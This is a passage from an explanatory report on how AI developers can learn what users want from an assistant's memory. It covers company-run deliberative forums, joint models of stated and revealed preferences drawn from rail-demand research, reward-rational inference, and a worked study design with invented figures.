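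Organisers influence the result before anyone speaks, even if they don't mean to, by writing the briefing materials and choosing the options. OpenAI selected the prompts and supplied all four responses, so participants couldn't rank any other response they would have liked better, although they could describe what they wanted in their own words. In the 2023 assembly, the organisers wrote two-thirds of the statements, but participants wrote the five that scored highest. Letting people add options is therefore a safeguard, as long as moderators don't remove the awkward ones.

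Outside experts can check the materials for balance, as an advisory committee did for the 2023 forum. A stronger test would have two teams with different views each write a version, and give each version to half of the groups. If both halves reach similar conclusions, critics will find it hard to attribute them to the framing.

### When a company sets the agenda

A company can run a fair discussion and still keep the most important questions out of it. The 2023 assembly removed the suggestion that humanity should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL", on the grounds that the organisers couldn't act on it. This was reasonable for an exercise about testing AI models, but it means the results can't show whether people wanted the models in the first place. Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 forum, and the proposals covered using past conversations to improve the user's experience. They did not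 cover using those conversations for advertising or to train new models, where the company's interests are more likely to conflict with those of its users.

The companies also decide what happens afterwards. OpenAI says that it is less likely to adopt a change the higher the rule is in its hierarchy, so the public has the least influence over the rules that users can't override. Meta (2024) said that the 2023 forum had been "important in shaping" its AI products, but did not name a feature. In *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025), Meta announced its assistant's memory and explained that the assistant could remember details when users asked it to and also pick them up from the conversation by itself. Telling people about this fits what participants wanted, but Meta may have planned to do so anyway. The forum did not ask whether memory should be on or off by default.

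Companies can reply that a discussion with no link to a decision-maker is likely to achieve even less, and that they have to consider law, security and cost. They are also right that participants don't bear responsibility for the outcome. Deliberations can instead address questions for government. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, an October 2025 poll, took its agenda from a Colorado law on automated decisions. But legislation won't settle most details of how an assistant behaves, so companies will continue to make many of these choices.

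So far, the exercises with the most discussion have had the least visible effect on products. OpenAI's participants never spoke to each other, yet the company published an account of changing its rules in response. Stanford's participants talked for a weekend, but the public record of what Meta changed is vague. A company could combine the strengths of both if, before the event, it published a list of decisions that are still open, let participants add to it, and promised a written answer to every proposal that wins a majority. If it rejects a proposal, it should explain why to the participants and ask whether the explanation changes their minds.

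## Combining the evidence and checking it against behaviour

A developer that has a survey, an experiment, a public discussion and usage logs may get four different answers about what people want from an assistant's memory. These sources differ in how noisy they are, whom they cover and sometimes what they measure, so averaging the answers would make little sense. It is better to estimate how much of the disagreement is noise and then look for the causes of the rest.

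### Putting answers and choices on one scale

Transport researchers have had this problem for decades, because they often have to forecast demand for trains that don't run yet. Records of real journeys contain no information about a new service. They also make it hard to separate the effects of time and cost, since faster journeys usually cost more. A survey can vary the two independently, but people may not do what they say. In *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990), Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa proposed estimating a single model from both kinds of data. In their study, commuters' stated intentions had predictive value as long as the analysis corrected for biases and random errors.

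The method gives each option a score, which adds up its features after multiplying each by a weight for how much people care about it. Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, write the scores like this:

- real choices: βx + αw + noise
- survey answers: βx + γz + noise

Here x stands for features that appear in both sources, such as price, and β for their weights, which must be the same in both. Each of the other terms applies to only one source. For example, γz can cover a general tendency to say yes in surveys, or interest in a service that doesn't exist yet. The scale factor μ is the typical size of the noise in real choices divided by its typical size in survey answers, so it is below 1 if the survey answers are noisier.

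Noise makes choices respond less to every feature. If V is the noise-free difference in score between two options, the chance of picking the first is 1/(1 + e^−V) in real choices and 1/(1 + e^−μV) in the survey. When μ is 0.4, a weight of 1.0 in real choices shows up as 0.4 in the survey. Researchers therefore can't compare weights from the two sources directly, but they can compare ratios of weights, because noise shrinks both weights in a ratio by the same factor.

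In an invented example, a developer sells some people real subscriptions that differ in price and in whether memory is switched off, and asks other people about the same options in a survey.

| Source | Weight of one dollar | Weight of memory switched off | Value of switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real choices | −0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0/0.50 = $2 |
| Survey answers | −0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80/0.20 = $4 |

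If a dollar counts the same in both sources, the scale factor is 0.20/0.50 = 0.4. Extra noise alone would then reduce the weight of memory from 1.0 to 0.4. The survey weight is 0.80, so the remaining 0.4 is a real discrepancy, which the developer has to explain. The next table shows how this affects the share of people who choose to have memory off.

| Extra price for memory off | Real choices | Survey, if only noise differed | Survey answers |
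|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 73% | 60% | 69% |
| $2 | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| $4 | 27% | 40% | 50% |

When switching memory off is free, the survey estimate is close to real demand (69% against 73%), but only by coincidence, because the noise and the discrepancy nearly cancel out. At $4, it is almost twice the real demand.

#### If a dollar doesn't count the same

This result depends heavily on the assumption about money, which is doubtful because people part with imaginary dollars more easily than real ones. Suppose instead that memory counts the same in both sources. The scale factor is then 0.80/1.0 = 0.8, and noise alone would change the weight of a dollar from −0.50 to −0.40. The survey weight is −0.20, half that, so respondents treated a hypothetical dollar as if it were worth 50 cents. Both accounts fit the four weights equally well. In the first, people exaggerate how much they want memory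 off, while in the second they report that preference accurately but give too little weight to money.

The choice between the two accounts matters most for a feature that only the survey covers. Suppose the survey also asked about an assistant that remembers recipes but forgets diagnoses, and this feature had a weight of 0.60. Dividing by 0.4 gives a weight of 1.5 in real choices, worth $3, while dividing by 0.8 gives 0.75, worth $1.50. If the feature were free, the developer would expect 82% of people to choose it on the first account and 68% on the second.

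Comparing more features that appear in both the survey and the real choices would help show whether memory or money is the exception. Memory probably is if the survey weights for storage period, tone and speed are all about 0.4 times the real ones, and money probably is if they are all about 0.8 times. But a bias that inflates every feature's weight by the same proportion can't be distinguished from a change in noise, so some of the developer's survey respondents should face real prices.

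#### What happened with the trains

The Japanese rail study shows how a joint estimate can hide a disagreement between real choices and survey answers. For business trips, real choices implied that travellers would pay about 1,500 yen to save an hour, and survey answers implied about 400. The joint estimate was about 560. The scale factor was 1.33 and not significantly different from 1, so noisier survey answers can't explain the gap.

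The paper's log-likelihoods, which measure how well each model fits, allow a rough test of whether the two sources share the same weights. Forcing the weights to be equal makes the fit significantly worse (p < 0.01). The evidence is weaker than this p-value suggests, because the calculation treats up to four answers from the same person as independent. Even so, the two sources may not agree, which matters to anyone using the 560 yen figure.

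The two sets of data also came from different people. Morikawa and colleagues took real choices from rail, bus and car passengers, but survey answers only from bus and car passengers. The train took two to three hours and the alternatives four to six, so the survey respondents had chosen the slower journey and may have cared less about time. A developer would have the same problem if it compared a survey of people who avoid its assistant with the logs of people who use it.

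For forecasting, the researchers took the general appeal of each type of transport from people's real choices rather than from the survey. This is sensible because it stops overall enthusiasm in the survey from inflating the forecast. It also guarantees that the model reproduces current market shares, so its match with them (73.5% for rail, against an actual 73.6%) is no evidence that it can predict. The model's forecast that running more high-grade trains would raise rail's share to 77.4% was the one worth checking.

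Developers often have attitude ratings as well as choices. *Discrete choice models incorporating revealed preferences and psychometric data* (Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and McFadden, 2002) extends the approach to these ratings, treating them as signs of qualities that researchers can't observe directly. For example, a user's ratings of a company's honesty could indicate how safe she thinks its assistant's memory is.

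### Treating everything as evidence of one goal

AI researchers have a more general version of this idea. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat instructions, comparisons, corrections and even pressing the off switch as choices that a person makes because of a single underlying goal. Like Armstrong and Mindermann, they represent the goal as a reward function. To interpret behaviour, an AI system needs to know what options the person had and what each would have led to. For instance, someone who turns a robot off preferred it standing still to whatever it was about to do.

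The formula is the same as before, with β measuring how reliably someone chooses well, but each kind of behaviour now has its own β. Suppose a user is at first equally likely to want memory on or off, and getting her wish is worth 1 to her. Each signal then multiplies the odds of the goal it favours by e^β. She says in a survey that she wants memory off. Her answer has a β of 1.5, so it multiplies the odds of "off" by about 4.5. But she has left memory on. Few people open the menu, so this signal has a β of only 0.2 and divides the odds by about 1.2. The odds that she wants memory off are therefore about 3.7 to 1, or a 79% chance. If the developer had given both signals the same β, they would have cancelled out.

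The formula for combining signals assumes that they are independent once we know the goal. Usage logs easily break this assumption. The user may not have made a decision on any of the ten days she left memory on, but if the developer counts each day as new evidence, the estimated chance that she wants it off falls from 79% to 38%.

Jeon and colleagues also warn that an AI can be wrong about which options a person was choosing from, for example if it assumes a user knew she could turn memory off when she didn't. The available options also help show what an instruction means. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by staying still, but someone who wanted it to stay still would have said so. Similarly, a user who says "don't bring up my diagnosis" probably isn't asking the AI to forget everything.

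Developers can measure β instead of guessing it. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) gave people tasks with a known goal and observed how well their behaviour matched it. Estimating β separately for each type of feedback led to better inferences than using a standard value of 1, even when people's mistakes were systematic. Overestimating β did the most harm, because an AI that assumes people are very reliable will treat a slip as strong evidence of what they want. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side.

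To apply this to memory, a developer could ask 100 people to set up an assistant for an imaginary user who wants it to forget everything. If 90 choose the right setting, β is ln(90/10), or about 2.2. If only 60 do, β is about 0.4. Because test participants are paying attention, the measured β is closer to an upper limit for ordinary users. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) combined six types of synthetic feedback, so it is less informative about how well such combinations work with real people.

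### When there is more than one goal

A model with a single goal can explain conflicting signals only as mistakes. This works when a user taps the wrong button, but fails in several situations that matter to AI developers.

The simplest problem in combining the evidence is that users want different things. If half want memory on and half want it off, a single goal for everyone implies that people are indifferent, when perhaps nobody is. An assistant can also affect people who don't use it, such as friends whose secrets it stores. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how to combine the preferences of several stakeholders ethically.

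One person can also have several goals. Someone who uses an assistant every day but would vote to ban it for everyone isn't making a mistake in either case, but a model that assumes she has one goal would treat her vote or her use as noise. The same is true of someone whose plans differ from what she wants in the moment. And if an assistant gradually changes what she wants, her signals from January and June reflect different goals.

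Noise should make users' words and behaviour conflict about equally often whatever the subject, so developers can look for patterns in the conflicts. If the two conflict in 40% of conversations about health and 5% of those about cooking, users probably want different things for the two subjects, and the developer should estimate their preferences for each separately. If what people do conflicts with the rule they want, more data won't reconcile the two.

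An alternative is to use each signal for a different purpose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes work that learns an objective from one type of feedback and safety limits from another. An assistant could similarly learn from ratings how often to mention remembered details, while following users' explicit instructions about what it must never store. If a user told it to forget a diagnosis, it would do so regardless of the ratings.

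### A full study of the memory default

The following procedure is for a developer that has to decide whether memory starts on or off.

1. Name the target. Here it is the starting setting that people would want once they understand what memory stores and have tried both settings. Before collecting data, write down which results would lead to which default.
2. Ask. Survey new users before they see the setting, and also people who avoid the product. Describe the exact setting, who can see the data and what users would lose without memory.
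3. Offer a real choice with balanced defaults. Among new users who agree to take part, start a random half with memory on and the other half with it off. Let everyone change the setting with one tap. After four weeks, ask them to try the other setting for four more, and let anyone refuse.
4. Inform. Show participants what the assistant has stored about them, who can see it and how to delete it. Then ask them to pick a setting, with neither option preselected and the order random.
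5. Ask again later. After three months, ask which starting setting they want now, without first reminding them what they picked. Delayed ratings of the assistant's replies can go in the same questionnaire.
6. Link the answers to behaviour, with consent.
7. Predict choices that the analysis hasn't used.
8. Publish the results, including those that disagree.

The survey questions can be about people's own experience. *Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada* (2026) used a phone app to record participants' journeys and then asked whether they would switch to another type of transport for a similar trip. An assistant could likewise show a user yesterday's reply with and without a remembered detail. Paying participants carries a risk, however. The Canadian study's 25-dollar reward attracted many fake accounts, some of which reported travelling in perfectly straight lines.

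Suppose the procedure gives these invented results:

| Measure | Memory off |
|---|---|
| Survey before using the assistant | 70% |
| Actual setting after four weeks, started with memory on | 10% |
| Actual setting after four weeks, started with memory off | 70% |
| Informed choice after trying both | 55% |

The second and third rows match the earlier example of random defaults, in which 60% of users keep any default and a quarter of the other 40%, or 10% of all users, want memory off. If that 40% don't change their minds, the other 45 percentage points in the last row come from the people who had kept their default. Three-quarters of that group (45 out of 60) wanted memory off, compared with a quarter of the active users. A developer that had learned only from active users would have chosen the wrong default for the passive majority.

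With 1,000 participants, the 55% has a margin of error of about three points, so a majority seems to want memory off. But the split is close enough that the developer should consider asking every new user. The 55% doesn't fully represent people who refused to try memory or to join the study, so the developer should report their survey answers next to it.

### Linking answers to use

Linking people's survey answers to their behaviour shows whether those who said they wanted memory off are the ones who switched it off. It can also make comparisons between users fairer. In *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025) use survey answers to sort people into types, without assuming that the answers predict what people will do.

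In a hypothetical case, 36% of users who read an explanation of memory switch memory off, compared with 18% of those who don't. The explanation seems to double the rate, but worried people may be more likely to read it. The table splits 1,000 users into two equal groups based on their earlier survey answers.

| Survey answer | Switched off, of those who read it | Switched off, of those who didn't |
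|---|---|---|
| Worried | 80 of 200 (40%) | 90 of 300 (30%) |
| Not worried | 10 of 50 (20%) | 45 of 450 (10%) |
| All | 90 of 250 (36%) | 135 of 750 (18%) |

Within each group, reading the explanation is associated with a difference of 10 points, not 18. Those 10 points are the effect of the explanation only if the survey captures everything that influences both reading and switching. Méango and colleagues show that researchers can calculate only a range for such an effect when answers and behaviour come from unlinked datasets. In their application, survey answers implied that poor health raises the chance of being out of work by about 24 points, while real choices implied a smaller effect. Adjusting the real choices for people's types made little difference, so most of that gap probably came from hypothetical bias. Showing the explanation to a random half of users would make this kind of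 adjustment unnecessary.

Companies can link survey or interview answers to usage data themselves. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) linked users' answers to a short survey with an automated, privacy-preserving analysis of their conversations, because people's reports may reflect how they see themselves more than what they do. For interviews completed on or after 23 March 2026, Anthropic's terms allow it to combine a participant's answers with aggregated, privacy-preserving summaries of how she uses Claude. It may also analyse several interviews with the same person together to see how her views change. Even where the terms allow linking, a study about privacy should ask for permission on the screen where people take part.

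Outside researchers can ask people to donate their data. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 users did so after reading about the risks and giving explicit consent. They had to share their conversations, while profile details and other files were optional. The memory study needs only a record of when someone viewed, changed or deleted the assistant's saved memories, so people will probably be more willing to donate.

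People who agree to donate their chat logs may differ from those who don't. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), donors were more likely to be single, had used the chatbot for longer and had told it more about themselves. Sehgal and colleagues found little difference between ChatGPT users who donated their data and those who didn't, but both groups had already passed one round of selection.

The problem should be worst when the subject is privacy. Suppose 400 of 1,000 users are very concerned about it, and half of them switch memory off, compared with 10% of the other 600. The true rate is 26%. If 20% of the concerned users and 60% of the others consent to having their survey answers linked to their settings, the rate in the linked data is only 17%. The developer can correct this by surveying everyone first and then giving the concerned users more weight, as long as those who consented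 behave like equally concerned people who didn't. The developer could then check the corrected rate against a count of how many users in the whole study have memory off, which doesn't need to be linked to their answers.

### Predicting and publishing

A model may fit the data it was built on but predict new choices poorly, so the developer should set aside some participants, fit the model on the rest and then use it to predict the choices of those set aside. The developer should compare the model's accuracy with that of a simple guess. If 55% of participants choose "off", predicting "off" for everyone is right 55% of the time. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, an agent with no personal information was right 65% of the time.

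Suppose survey answers alone predict 62% of these choices, usage alone predicts 64%, and both together predict 70%. Each source then contains information the other lacks, so both are worth keeping. If both together predict only 64%, the survey adds nothing to the prediction, though it may still be needed to learn what rule people want for everyone.

The prediction target is the informed choice from step 4, because a model that predicts people will keep their current setting could be right 90% of the time and contain no information about what they want.

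Publishing every row of the results table, along with the rule from step 1, makes it harder for a company to report only the number it likes. Independent analysts also help. In 2026, Anthropic let outside groups analyse roughly 250,000 conversations and publish the results, even inconvenient ones. It kept the right to review their work only for user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, confidential information and accuracy. This is a good model, although a company and its critics may disagree about what is accurate.

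### Judging someone else's study

Few studies will do all of this. The checklist shows what to look for and which results should make a reader less confident in the conclusion.

| Question | What should lower confidence |
|---|---|
| Did the researchers name the decision and the target in advance? | They call a setting "what users want" only after seeing who kept it |
| Who is missing? | The study covers only current users, or few people agreed to linking and nobody compared them with the rest |
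| Do the words and the behaviour concern the same options? | General worry fails to predict one specific act, and the researchers conclude that people don't care |
| Did people know their options? | Changing the default or the order changes the result a lot |
| Are the comparisons between the same people? | Two averages differ, and the researchers call individuals inconsistent |
| Did they allow for different amounts of noise? | They compare raw weights, or the result reverses when a different feature sets the scale |
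| How many independent decisions are there? | Millions of clicks come from a few thousand people, or inaction counts again every day |
| Can the model predict new choices? | It barely beats guessing the most common answer |
| Do people stand by their choices? | Many change their minds after learning what the setting does |
| Who controlled publication? | The sponsor benefits from the result and has published only the measures that agree |

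Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) shows how to apply the list. It reports that wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how people approached AI than to how much they used Claude. *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) says the company surveyed 2,192 users in March, questioned 624 of them again in September and matched the answers to usage data. The matching is a strength because it doesn't rely on people's memory of how much they use Claude. But only 28% answered the second survey, and people who had stopped using Claude may have been less likely to reply.

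The study's main comparison, between how deliberately people used AI and how much they used it, also isn't quite fair. Participants reported their own wellbeing and how deliberately they used AI, while the amount of use came from logs. Someone in a good mood may rate herself higher on both questions, which would create a link between the two ratings without affecting the logs. Measuring deliberate use through behaviour, such as whether people stop when they had planned to, would make the comparison fairer.
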